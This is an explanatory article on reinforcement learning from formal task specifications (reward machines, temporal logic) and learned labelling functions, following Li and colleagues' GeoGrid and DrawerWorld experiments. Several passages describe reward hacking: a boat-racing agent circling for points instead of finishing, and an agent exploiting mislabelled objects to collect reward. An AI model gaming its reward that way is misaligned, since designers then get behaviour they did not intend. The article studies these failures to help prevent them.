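# Training an agent from a formal task specification without a hand-written reward function

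## What the agent is given and what is missing

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Normally a programmer writes the code that produces this number. In one line of research, a person instead states the task in a formal language, such as an automaton or a formula of temporal logic (a logic with operators like "eventually" and "until"), and the agent computes its own rewards from that statement. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train agents this way in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, and nobody tells their agent during training whether it is succeeding.

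### The basic terms, and a small world

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and transition probabilities $P$ that depend only on the current state and action. A distribution $\mu$ picks the starting state. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives the reward $r_{t+1}$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards

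$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at step 10 adds about 0.35 to the return, and the same reward at step 20 adds about 0.12. The agent therefore has a reason to hurry.

Li and colleagues use a running example called GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 gridworld containing six objects, which are triangles and circles in red, green and blue. The objects start each episode in random cells. The state is an image-like array that records the colour and shape in every cell and the agent's own position. One task is to reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it completes the sequence and 0 before that. Hand-written reward code for this task would need to check which object is in the agent's cell at each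 step and track how much of the sequence is done, since reaching a blue circle earns the reward only if the agent has already reached a red triangle and then a green object.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

For GeoGrid that code would be short and probably correct, but experts get even simple cases wrong. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. It also describes a study that asked 30 experts to train an agent in a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. It should avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward function is just four numbers, one for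 each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted.

One problem is that the experts tended to treat reward as a grade for each situation, while the learning algorithm adds the grades up. For example, a bonus for quenching thirst can keep the agent from eating, though it looks harmless because the agent has to drink before it can eat. If "hungry and not thirsty" earns at least as much as "fed", the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode.

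Designers add such bonuses because an agent that receives 1 for success and 0 otherwise often succeeds too rarely to learn. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post, describes a well-known case of a stand-in reward that failed. In a boat-racing game, the score came from hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players and never finished the race.

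Language models now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes the usual loop, in which a model writes candidate reward functions as Python code, a learner trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically perform far better than human-written ones. In *RDA* (Reward Design Agent, 2026), a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, splits the task into subtasks and looks for the one at which a policy fails. Automating reward design saves labour, but it does not ensure that the reward matches what the designer intended. In the benchmark's humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies exceeded 75% of the score from the environment's own reward function, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of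 the paper, but a larger panel would probably have agreed, because the policies flail about instead of walking.

### The labelling function

A formal specification handles part of the job. Its writer describes the task with propositions, symbols that are true or false in each state, instead of coordinates and contact forces. GeoGrid has five propositions, $R$, $G$, $B$, $\triangle$ and $\bigcirc$, each true when the agent stands on an object of that colour or shape. A reward machine can then express the three-part task above and track progress through it. The machine is a finite automaton that reads the true propositions at each step, changes state and emits a reward.

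Something still has to decide which propositions are true. This is the labelling function,

$$L : S \to 2^{AP},$$

where $AP$ is the set of propositions and $2^{AP}$ the set of all its subsets. When the agent stands on a red triangle, $L(s) = \{R, \triangle\}$; on an empty cell, $L(s)$ is the empty set.

Li and colleagues note that in nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages, researchers write this function by hand on top of the environment's simulator. This is convenient because the simulator stores the exact position of every object, so checking whether "the box is lifted" only requires comparing two heights. A robot with a camera can't look up these positions. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training one agent on many temporal-logic tasks, acknowledges that it assumes correct labels, "like most work" of its kind, and leaves uncertain labels to future work.

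Even where the numbers exist, writing the labelling function is tedious. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must pick up a particular box. The single proposition "the robot is at the right box" stands for three conditions: the robot is within a distance $r$ of the object, the object's ID is H123, and its weight is below 10. Someone has to write the distance test and the lookup in the inventory database, and probably can't reuse the result for the next task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) notes that the labelling function has to be general enough to serve many tasks in an environment and specific enough for each one, so its author either keeps extending it or tries to foresee every task at the start.

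Both groups replace the hand-written reward function with logical formulas over the state, such as an inequality between the robot's position and the box's. This seems to be an improvement when the state is made of named quantities. The benefit is less clear for an agent that receives pixels, because nobody can write an inequality between pixel values that means "the box is lifted".

When a reward machine is itself learned from experience, errors in detecting events also lead to incorrect machines, as Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. They note that most methods for learning reward machines this way assume a perfect labelling function, but real sensors and detectors are rarely perfect.

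### The problem as Li and colleagues state it

Li and colleagues assume that a true labelling function $L^*$ exists and that the agent cannot consult it. The agent has four things to work with:

- an environment $M = \langle S, A, P, \mu, \gamma \rangle$, which is a Markov decision process with the rewards and terminal states taken out;
- a finite set of propositions $AP$;
- a grounding dataset $D = \{\langle \tau^i, \omega^i \rangle\}_{i=1}^{N}$, where each $\tau^i$ is a recorded trajectory and $\omega^i$ lists the propositions that $L^*$ makes true at each of its states;
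- a specification $\mathcal{R}$, in the form of a reward machine over $AP$.

The dataset is fixed before the task is specified. Whoever labels it does not need to know which specification will follow, and the same dataset must work for any reward machine over the same propositions. Once the agent has the specification, it may run any number of episodes in the environment, but it sees only states, without rewards or labels. It then commits to a policy, which the researchers score with $L^*$.

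The agent must learn a policy of the form $\pi_{\mathcal{R}}(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the whole history of states and actions up to time $t$. With access to $L^*$, the agent could run the reward machine alongside the environment and would need only the current environment state and machine state to choose an action. Without $L^*$, it cannot be certain which machine state it is in. For example, it may wrongly believe it has already visited the green object.

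The specification is not enough by itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues give the example of a boss who says "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*". An employee would know that there are two things to deal with in a set order and that the second gets thrown away, but couldn't start the job or recognise when it was finished. The agent is in the same position with $R$ and $\triangle$. Exchanging the symbols $R$ and $B$ everywhere in the GeoGrid specification gives an equally good reward machine for a different task. Only the dataset, not the automaton, connects either version to the colours on the board. Connecting propositions to what the agent observes is called grounding.

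### The true task and the surrogate task

From the dataset the agent learns an approximate labelling function $\hat{L}$. This gives two tasks that share an environment and a specification and differ only in who does the labelling:

$$\text{true task: } \langle M, \mathcal{R}, L^* \rangle \qquad\qquad \text{surrogate task: } \langle M, \mathcal{R}, \hat{L} \rangle .$$

The agent trains on the surrogate task because it can compute rewards only for that task, but its score comes from the true task. The two tasks give the same rewards on any trajectory where $\hat{L}$ and $L^*$ agree at every step.

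But suppose $\hat{L}$ mislabels green circles as blue. The agent visits a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a green circle. The true labels are $\{R, \triangle\}$, $\{G, \triangle\}$ and $\{G, \bigcirc\}$, so under them the reward machine would still need a blue object and would have given no reward. But $\hat{L}$ labels the last stop $\{B, \bigcirc\}$, so the machine finishes and gives a reward of 1, and training reinforces the mistake. Exploitation of such errors that looks deliberate is called reward hacking.

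### What exactly has gone

It would be easy to read "without a hand-written reward function" as "without anyone choosing rewards", and that is not right. Each edge of a reward machine carries a logical condition and a number. The last edge of the GeoGrid task has the condition $B \wedge \neg\triangle$ (blue and not a triangle) and the number 1. If $u_{t-1}$ is the machine state before step $t$, the reward at that step is

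$$r_t = \delta_r\big(u_{t-1},\, L(s_t)\big),$$

where $\delta_r$ looks up the number on the edge. A person still writes $\delta_r$, as part of the specification. The missing piece is $L$, the code that ties those numbers to states of the world.

Some of the old difficulty remains, because someone still has to choose the reward values. Another GeoGrid task tells the agent to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and never to touch a triangle, with a reward of 1 for finishing and −1 for touching a triangle. If an agent touches a triangle in 2% of its attempts and otherwise finishes, its average reward per attempt, ignoring discounting, is $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$. With a penalty of −100, the average would be $0.98 - 2 = -1.02$, and the agent would do better to stay put. The experts in the food-and-water gridworld could also choose reward values badly, but there is less room for error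 because many tasks need only a single reward of 1 at the end.

### Who needs what

Methods in this area differ mostly in the outside help they assume. The four most important kinds are a reward from the environment during learning, a supplied labelling function, a labelled dataset, and a model already trained on large amounts of other data. According to Li and colleagues, the few earlier methods that worked without a supplied labelling function relied on an external reward instead.

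*RM-VLM* (2026) builds a reward machine from a task description in ordinary language and grounds it with a vision-language model. It estimates the model's error rates using true labels on some trajectories. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call the reliance on a predefined labelling function "a critical bottleneck" and recover both the function and the reward machine from an expert's behaviour.

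| Family of methods | Reward function | Labelling function | Labelled data | Pretrained model | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No | No | |
| Specification with correct labels supplied (*PlatoLTL*) | No | Yes | No | No | |
| Formulas over the state (Olivieri and colleagues; Krug and Neider) | Only if the agent must learn the machine | No | No | No | A state made of named quantities |
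| Learning the machine from noisy labels (Parac and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with errors | No | No | |
| Earlier methods with no labelling function supplied | Yes | No | In some cases | No | |
| Learning from an expert (Shehab and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | The expert's policy and a model of the environment |
| Model-written reward code (*RDA*) | No, the model writes it | No | No | Yes | Information about the environment |
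| Model-supplied labels (*RM-VLM*) | No | No, the model does the labelling | Some, to measure errors | Yes | |
| Self-generated reward (Li and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No | |

The method from Shehab and colleagues requires more than its four "no" entries suggest. They assume that the expert's action probabilities are available after every possible history up to some length, and they prove that a length of $|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$ is enough, where $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of machine states. For a world with 64 states and a machine with at most four, that is 1,024 steps. The expert must also already know how to do the task, so the method can't be used for a task nobody has done yet.

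The single yes for Li and colleagues also needs a qualification. They labelled the recorded trajectories in their experiments with a hand-written labelling function, so the experiments still depended on the code that the agent does without. They suggest that human annotators or self-supervised learning could supply the labels instead. Using annotators, at least, seems plausible, because a person can tell from a recording whether the box is off the table without knowing how to program the test.

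## Writing the task as a formal specification

Formally, the reward machine that Li and colleagues use as a specification is a tuple

$$\mathcal{R} = \langle U, u_0, F, AP, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle .$$

$U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ is the initial state, $F \subset U$ is the set of terminal states, and $AP$ is the set of propositions. The transition function $\delta_u : U \times 2^{AP} \to U$ gives the next machine state, and the reward function $\delta_r : U \times 2^{AP} \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward. At each step $t \geq 1$, the machine reads the set $\omega_t$ of true propositions, emits $r_t = \delta_r(u_{t-1}, \omega_t)$ and moves to $u_t = \delta_u(u_{t-1}, \omega_t)$. It stops when it enters a terminal state.

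The writer specifies these functions by listing edges $\langle u, u', \varphi, r \rangle$. Full tables would be tedious to write, since GeoGrid's five propositions already give $2^5 = 32$ possible sets for each machine state. If the machine is in $u$ and the true propositions satisfy the condition $\varphi$, it moves to $u'$ and emits $r$. If no edge applies, it stays in its current state and emits 0.

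### Three triangles, and then none

The task "red triangle, then green triangle, then blue triangle" needs four states and three edges:

$$\langle u_0, u_1, R \wedge \triangle, 0 \rangle, \quad \langle u_1, u_2, G \wedge \triangle, 0 \rangle, \quad \langle u_2, u_3, B \wedge \triangle, 1 \rangle,$$

with $u_3$ terminal. Suppose an agent wanders over several objects:

| Step | True propositions | Machine state | Reward |
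|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $G, \triangle$ | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | $R, \triangle$ | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | $B, \triangle$ | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | $G, \triangle$ | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0 |
| 5 | none | $u_2 \to u_2$ | 0 |
| 6 | $B, \triangle$ | $u_2 \to u_3$ | 1 |

The agent is on the blue triangle at steps 3 and 6, but it receives a reward only at step 6. If the last edge led back to $u_0$ instead of to a terminal state, the agent could repeat the sequence and receive a reward of 1 each time. The machine would not need to count the repetitions, because the return sums the rewards.

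Adding a constraint takes more care. In the earlier task of visiting red, blue and green objects in order without touching a triangle, it is tempting to use the conditions $R$, $B$ and $G$ for the three steps and add an edge with the condition $\triangle$ to a failure state $u_4$. But on a red triangle both $R$ and $\triangle$ are true, so two edges would apply at once and $\delta_u$ would no longer be a function. The colour edges have to exclude triangles:

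$$\langle u_0, u_1, R \wedge \neg\triangle, 0 \rangle, \quad \langle u_1, u_2, B \wedge \neg\triangle, 0 \rangle, \quad \langle u_2, u_3, G \wedge \neg\triangle, 1 \rangle,$$

$$\langle u_i, u_4, \triangle, -1 \rangle \ \text{ for } i = 0, 1, 2.$$

The single constraint required three new edges and changes to the three old ones. If the writer forgets the edge from $u_2$, the agent can touch triangles freely during the last stage of the task.

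### The limits of a machine's memory

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general definition, in which each machine state outputs a reward function over environment states and actions. A machine could then reward a robot for speed in one phase and for saving energy in the next. Li and colleagues use the kind that outputs a single number, which *Reward Machines* calls a simple reward machine.

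Either kind has finitely many states, so its memory is limited. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it can distinguish histories only as far as a finite set of regular expressions can. It can require five visits to the coffee machine by using about five extra states, but it can't give a reward equal to the number of visits so far. In *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan list extensions that lift this limit, including one that adds a stack and another that adds counters. A machine with two counters can express anything a computer can compute.

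### Linear temporal logic

Constraints such as "never touch a triangle" are easier to write in linear temporal logic (LTL). It adds operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds at some step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.
- $\Diamond\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
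- $\Box\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.

The three-triangle task becomes $\Diamond(R \wedge \triangle \wedge \Diamond(G \wedge \triangle \wedge \Diamond(B \wedge \triangle)))$. The colour task with its constraint is

$$\Diamond(R \wedge \Diamond(B \wedge \Diamond G)) \wedge \Box\neg\triangle ,$$

where the constraint is one extra clause at the end.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives a less obvious example from a Minecraft-like world: collect wood and iron in any order, then use the factory. The formula is $\Diamond(wood \wedge \Diamond factory) \wedge \Diamond(iron \wedge \Diamond factory)$. It requires a factory visit after the wood and a factory visit after the iron. The later of the two follows both, so a visit between collecting the wood and the iron is not enough.

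A formula and a machine that seem to describe the same task can differ. "Eventually" includes the present, so $\Diamond(p \wedge \Diamond q)$ is true if $p$ and $q$ hold at the same moment, while a machine that follows one edge per step needs two steps. This makes no difference in GeoGrid, because no object has two colours, but it matters for a robot that can lift two boxes at once. Putting $\mathsf{X}$ before the inner $\Diamond$ requires $q$ to hold at a later moment than $p$.

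LTL describes infinite sequences, but training episodes usually end, so researchers often use LTLf, which has the same syntax but is interpreted over finite traces. A trace is the sequence of sets of true propositions. Some formulas mean something different in LTLf. For example, $\Box\Diamond p$ means in LTL that $p$ holds infinitely often, but in LTLf it means only that $p$ holds at the last step. If a patrol task is written this way in LTLf, the agent needs to visit the place only once, at the end.

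### From a formula to a reward machine

Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format into which a program can translate many languages, including LTLf and regular expressions. The user writes pairs $(r : \varphi)$, which give the agent reward $r$ at every step where the trace so far satisfies $\varphi$. The program turns $\varphi$ into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, then puts the reward $r$ on every transition into an accepting state.

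Their worked example is an office gridworld in which the agent has to fetch coffee ($c$) and bring it to an office ($o$) without stepping on a decoration ($d$). The formula $\Box\neg d \wedge \Diamond(c \wedge \Diamond o)$ seems to cover this. But once the agent has delivered the coffee, every longer trace also satisfies the formula as long as the agent avoids decorations, so the agent would collect a reward at every step from then on. They add a third clause:

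$$\Box\neg d \;\wedge\; \Diamond(c \wedge \Diamond o) \;\wedge\; \Box\big(c \to \Box(o \leftrightarrow final)\big),$$

where $final$ is true only at the last step of the trace. After getting the coffee, the agent may be at the office only at the end. With a reward of 1, the translation gives this machine:

| Machine state | Condition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | $c \wedge \neg d$ | Has coffee | 0 |
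| No coffee yet | $d$ | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | $o \wedge \neg d$ | Delivered | 1 |
| Has coffee | $d$ | Failed | 0 |
| Delivered | anything | Failed | 0 |

The last row is correct, though it looks odd. If the trace continues after the delivery, the office visit is no longer at the final step, so the longer trace does not satisfy the formula. The agent keeps the reward it has already received.

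Alechina and Logan avoid the repeated reward more simply, by making the accepting state terminal. They also suggest a reward of $-\infty$ for violating the specification. This works if the agent can avoid violations entirely, but if every policy has some chance of a violation, they all have an expected return of $-\infty$ and the agent has no reason to prefer a careful one.

When there are several formula-reward pairs, the combined machine tracks all the automata at once and adds their rewards. Camacho and colleagues prove that it gives the same rewards as the formulas on every trace, though whether this preserves the best policy also depends on how the agent uses the machine. The combined machine can be large because the automata's sizes multiply, so automata with 4, 3 and 5 states can produce a machine with 60. In the worst case, a single LTLf formula of length $n$ also produces an automaton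 with on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states, but tools such as Spot and LTLf2DFA work well on many practical formulas.

### Deadlines, quantities and objects

Neither reward machines nor LTL has a convenient way to say "within 30 steps". A machine can do it with about 30 extra states, and LTL with 30 nested uses of "next". Signal temporal logic (STL) puts time limits on the operators and replaces propositions with inequalities over measured quantities. One task in Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, concerns a single number $x$. Whenever $x$ goes above 3 or below −3, it must return to the range between −2 and 2 within 30 steps:

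$$\Box\big((x > 3 \vee x < -3) \to \Diamond_{[0,30]}(-2 < x < 2)\big).$$

STL also has a robustness score, which measures how well a trace satisfies a formula. If $x$ must always stay below 6 and peaks at 5.5, the score is 0.5, the smallest margin along the trace. Researchers use this score as a training reward, but it depends on the whole history, so Bozkurt and colleagues use a reward machine with clocks instead. A new excursion may need its own clock while earlier clocks are still running, so the memory can grow without limit. Their method caps the memory and treats any overflow as failure.

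The first-order language of Olivieri and colleagues also puts quantities inside the formula. A car that must visit points $A$ and $B$ in order, while keeping its $x$ coordinate within bounds, has the specification

$$\Box(x_{min} \leq x \leq x_{max}) \wedge \Diamond\big(dist(A) < r_A \wedge \Diamond\, dist(B) < r_B\big),$$

where $dist$ is the car's distance to a point. A program replaces the three tests with letters, giving $\Box\alpha_1 \wedge \Diamond(\alpha_2 \wedge \Diamond\alpha_3)$, and builds an ordinary automaton. During training, a solver works out which letters are true.

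The language also has "for every" and "there exists", so one formula could cover every box in a warehouse, however many there are. The experiments test only arithmetic, on a simulated car and a robot arm, so the support for using the language with objects is only theoretical. Because no algorithm can decide every question in the full language, the paper removes the operator that compares a variable with its own value at the next step. Without it, the language has no direct way to say "the box never gets lower from one step to the next".

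| Language | Repetition | Graded reward | Deadlines | Quantities | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine (simple) | A loop in the machine | Any number on any edge | About one state per step allowed | Only through propositions | A proposition for each |
| LTLf with rewards | A reward each time the formula holds | One number per formula, added up | Nested "next" | Only through propositions | A proposition for each |
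| STL | Yes | Robustness score | Built in | Inequalities | An inequality for each |
| First-order LTLf (Olivieri and colleagues) | As in LTLf | As in LTLf | As in LTLf | Arithmetic and other data types | "For every", "there exists" |

The choice of language depends first on what the agent observes. If it sees only pixels, STL and the first-order language are hard to use. Among the propositional languages, a reward machine suits tasks with loops or different rewards at different stages, because the writer can see each reward on its edge. LTLf suits tasks with many constraints.

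The hardest GeoGrid task in Li and colleagues, called Logic, shows how much shorter a formula can be. The agent must visit all six objects, both red ones before any blue one and both blue ones before any green one. Their reward machine has 10 states and 18 edges. The machine must remember which of the two objects of the current colour the agent has visited, which accounts for nine states plus a terminal one. Twelve edges record progress, and six end the episode when the agent visits something too early. In LTLf, six clauses are enough:

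$$\neg B \,\mathsf{U}\, (R \wedge \triangle), \quad \neg B \,\mathsf{U}\, (R \wedge \bigcirc), \quad \neg G \,\mathsf{U}\, (B \wedge \triangle), \quad \neg G \,\mathsf{U}\, (B \wedge \bigcirc), \quad \Diamond(G \wedge \triangle), \quad \Diamond(G \wedge \bigcirc).$$

### Letting a language model write it

Most people would rather describe a task in English. Li and colleagues tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), could turn English task descriptions into reward machines without being shown examples. The prompt explained the output format, described the gridworld and listed the five propositions with their meanings. Each model made five attempts at each of four tasks, and the researchers checked every machine by hand.

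GPT-4o was right every time on the three-triangle sequence, its repeating version and the colour task that forbids triangles. It failed all five attempts at Logic, each time because of one wrong transition. o3 got all 20 attempts right, and its machines had the same structure as the researchers' own. However, the test was small and the English prompts were unusually careful. The prompt for the sequence task, for example, states that the reward comes only after the final step and that the episode never ends otherwise. Anyone who can write such a prompt has already worked out much of the specification.

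Models score lower on larger tests from 2026, mostly because the formulas are harder. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) randomly generated 1,475 LTL formulas and described each in English in four ways. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly when the prompt included a few examples, and GPT-5.5 translated 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. The size of the corresponding automaton was the strongest predictor of failure, and the length of the English sentence mattered little.

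These numbers probably understate how well the models handle ordinary requests, which rarely contain randomly nested conditions. Some errors came from the English paraphrases themselves. Reviewers rewrote 29% of the paraphrases after checking those that every model had got wrong, and this raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. However, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 48% when the sentences were robot instructions about coloured regions instead of abstract symbols. Newer models would probably do better, but translations still need to be checked before they are used for training.

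Choosing the right propositions is a separate difficulty. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) requires the translation to use propositions defined in a given context. GPT-4o without examples was right only 8.3% of the time, and the paper's own system reached 27.8%. GPT-4o often produced valid formulas with names that did not exist in the context. It is an old model, but this mistake matters here because the agent has learned a fixed set of propositions and can't use a new one.

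Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, built a translator that answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction instead of generating text. It uses a classifier with 421 million parameters. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it decides whether there is a place to visit, whether there is one to avoid, and which places these are. A fixed program then assembles the formula from the answers, which rules out invented names and syntax errors. On a benchmark of instructions for a mine rover, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model in the comparison, and it is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. However, this version can express only patterns that an expert has included in its questions. A second version builds nested formulas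 one level at a time, but an early mistake affects everything below it.

Other systems, including *RM-VLM* and *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), generate the reward machine as one part of a larger pipeline. In *ARM-FM*, a second model critiques the first model's reward machine, and a person may correct it.

### Checking the specification before training

Finding a mistake in the specification takes little effort before training and much more afterwards. The checks below need no environment or learned labelling function because they run on hand-typed labels.

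The writer should check the structure first. No two edges out of the same state should apply at once unless they lead to the same state with the same reward, and every edge should have a condition that can occur. $R \wedge \neg R$ is contradictory in any world, while $R \wedge G$ is impossible only in worlds like GeoGrid, where each cell holds at most one object. Bayat and colleagues removed formulas of the second kind from their robot test, such as one that required the robot to be in two separate regions at once. They also removed formulas that no trace satisfies or that every trace satisfies. For a reward machine, the writer should search the graph using only labels that can occur, and confirm that the search reaches every state and that success is reachable from every state other than failure.

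Then run the machine on good and bad traces. For the colour task without triangles, these four catch several common mistakes:

| Trace | Correct total reward | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle, blue circle, green circle | 1 | The task is impossible to complete |
| Red circle, green circle, blue circle | 0 | The order does not matter |
| Red triangle | −1 | The colour edge overrides the constraint |
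| Red circle, blue circle, green triangle | −1 | The constraint is missing on the last leg |

For small machines, the writer can test every non-terminal state with every set of propositions that can occur. A GeoGrid cell is empty or holds one of six objects, so only 7 of the 32 sets are possible. The colour machine has three non-terminal states, which makes 21 cases to check, and the Logic machine has nine, which makes 63. Checking those 63 cases would have exposed any of GPT-4o's wrong transitions, as long as the person checking knew the right answers. The writer can also specify the task twice, once as a machine and once as a formula, and have a program compare the two automata, because two independent versions are less likely to contain the same mistake.

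Missing constraints are harder to find, because the machine does exactly what its writer specified. The writer can look for traces that earn full reward with the least effort or in the most objectionable way. The formula $\Box(R \to \Diamond B)$, "after every red object, go to a blue one", is true for an agent that never moves off an empty cell. The three-triangle machine gives full reward to an agent that touches every other object first. No program can decide whether that is a fault, because it depends on what the writer wanted.

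Bayat and colleagues translate the formula back into English for users who don't read logic, and ask them to approve it before continuing. They translate with fixed grammatical rules because a language model could hide an error in the formula. They have not yet measured how many mistakes users catch this way. The sentences follow the formula's structure closely, and a user may well approve a long one without working through it.

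### Specifications that are too coarse

A specification can pass all these checks and still contain too little detail to be useful. In the thesis summary *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar (2026) describes coarse and under-specified formulas as a common obstacle and proposes refining them automatically.

Refinement can mean adding a requirement that the writer forgot, which changes what counts as success and so needs the writer's approval. It can also mean splitting a difficult step into easier ones, which is meant only to help the agent learn but can change the task by accident. In DrawerWorld, a simulated robot environment with two drawers and three boxes, "lift the green box" could become "open the drawer, then lift the green box". That helps when the box is in a closed drawer, but when the box is already on the table, the robot has to open a drawer unnecessarily.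 Li and colleagues' version requires the robot to reveal the box only if it is in a closed drawer.

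## Learning from recorded data what the symbols mean

A specification can pass every check on paper and still contain nothing but symbols. The agent learns what they refer to from the grounding dataset, by treating each proposition as a yes-or-no question about the current state. Li and colleagues train a neural network that takes in a state and outputs, for each proposition, a probability that it is true. Let $p_x$ be the output for proposition $x$, and let $y_x$ be 1 if the dataset labels $x$ as true in that state and 0 if not. The training loss for the state is the binary cross-entropy

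$$-\sum_{x \in AP} \big[\, y_x \log p_x + (1 - y_x) \log (1 - p_x) \,\big].$$

If the agent is standing on a red triangle, the loss term for $R$ is about 0.1 when the network gives $R$ a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. After training, $\hat{L}(s)$ is normally the set of propositions with a probability above one half.

The network has a separate output for each proposition because several can be true at once. With a single output, it would need a class for every possible set of true propositions, which means 32 classes for GeoGrid's five propositions and 2,048 for DrawerWorld's eleven. However, separate outputs can contradict each other. For example, the network can classify an object as both red and green. Counting these contradictions is an easy way to find errors without any labels.

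The networks are small. The one for DrawerWorld has a single hidden layer of 1,600 units, and training took at most half an hour on one GPU. Li and colleagues held out 10% of the trajectories and used them to choose settings such as the learning rate. Holding out whole trajectories matters because neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so a random split of the steps would put near-copies of the training data into the held-out set. They then retrained on all the trajectories, so measuring the final network's accuracy would require newly labelled recordings.

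### The two datasets

For GeoGrid, Li and colleagues recorded 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps each, or 500,000 labelled steps, in which the agent moved at random. Two of the 64 cells hold a red object, so the agent is on one about 3% of the time, which gives roughly 15,000 examples of $R$. About 4% of the trajectories complete the three-triangle sequence by chance, and almost none visit all six objects in the order that the Logic task requires.

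The DrawerWorld data consists of 350 trajectories of varying length, recorded by driving the robot by hand in the simulator, because a gripper moving at random almost never lifts a box. Each recording started with the drawers and boxes in a random arrangement. The eleven propositions include one for each of the two drawers, true when it is open, and one for each of the three boxes, true when the robot has lifted it. The other six each state whether a given box is in a given drawer.

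In these recordings the robot opens and closes drawers, picks up boxes and moves them around. It never tries to handle more than one box in a recording, though in a few the gripper bumps into a second one. This restriction was deliberate. One of the later tasks is to pick up all three boxes in order, which the agent can't learn by copying a recording.

### Why symbols need less data than whole tasks

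GeoGrid's five propositions give ten literals (a literal is a proposition or its negation). The condition on an edge of a reward machine can combine these literals in any way with "and" and "or". There are 32 possible sets of true propositions, and a condition is either true or false for each set, so there are $2^{32}$ distinct conditions, or about 4.3 billion. A network with five outputs is enough to evaluate all of them, because the truth values of the five propositions determine whether each condition is true.

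This number is too high for GeoGrid itself. Only 7 of the 32 sets can occur there, so at most $2^7 = 128$ conditions differ in practice. The argument still holds, because a reward machine can chain even a few conditions into an unlimited number of tasks.

A model that learns to recognise whole tasks needs examples of them being completed. The DrawerWorld dataset has no successful example of picking up the red, blue and green boxes in order, so if a model were trained to predict the reward for that task, every reward in its training data would be zero. The labelling function only needs examples of each box being lifted, which can come from different recordings. Li and colleagues say the dataset has to cover the states well, but not the possible trajectories.

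Covering the states can be hard because the detectors must also work in combinations that the recordings lack. If every red object in the data were a triangle, the network could learn to recognise $R$ by shape and would then fail on red circles. In DrawerWorld, the random starting arrangements help because the other two boxes lie in many different places while the robot lifts one. But the recordings probably never show two boxes in the air at once, so the network's output would be unreliable there.

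### Choosing the propositions and the recordings

A specification can only refer to what the propositions describe. The DrawerWorld recordings include a box placed on top of a drawer, but no proposition describes this, so a specification cannot require or forbid it. Adding that proposition later would require going back to label the recordings for it, but the robot would not have to repeat its actions.

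A proposition must also be decidable from a single state, because that is the only input to $\hat{L}$. "The robot has lifted the red box" works if it means that the box is in the air now. If it means that the robot lifted the box at some point in the episode, the reward machine should keep track of that. Combinations of existing propositions don't need their own propositions. "Some box is lifted" is the disjunction of three existing ones, and a separate detector for it would need more labels and could contradict the others.

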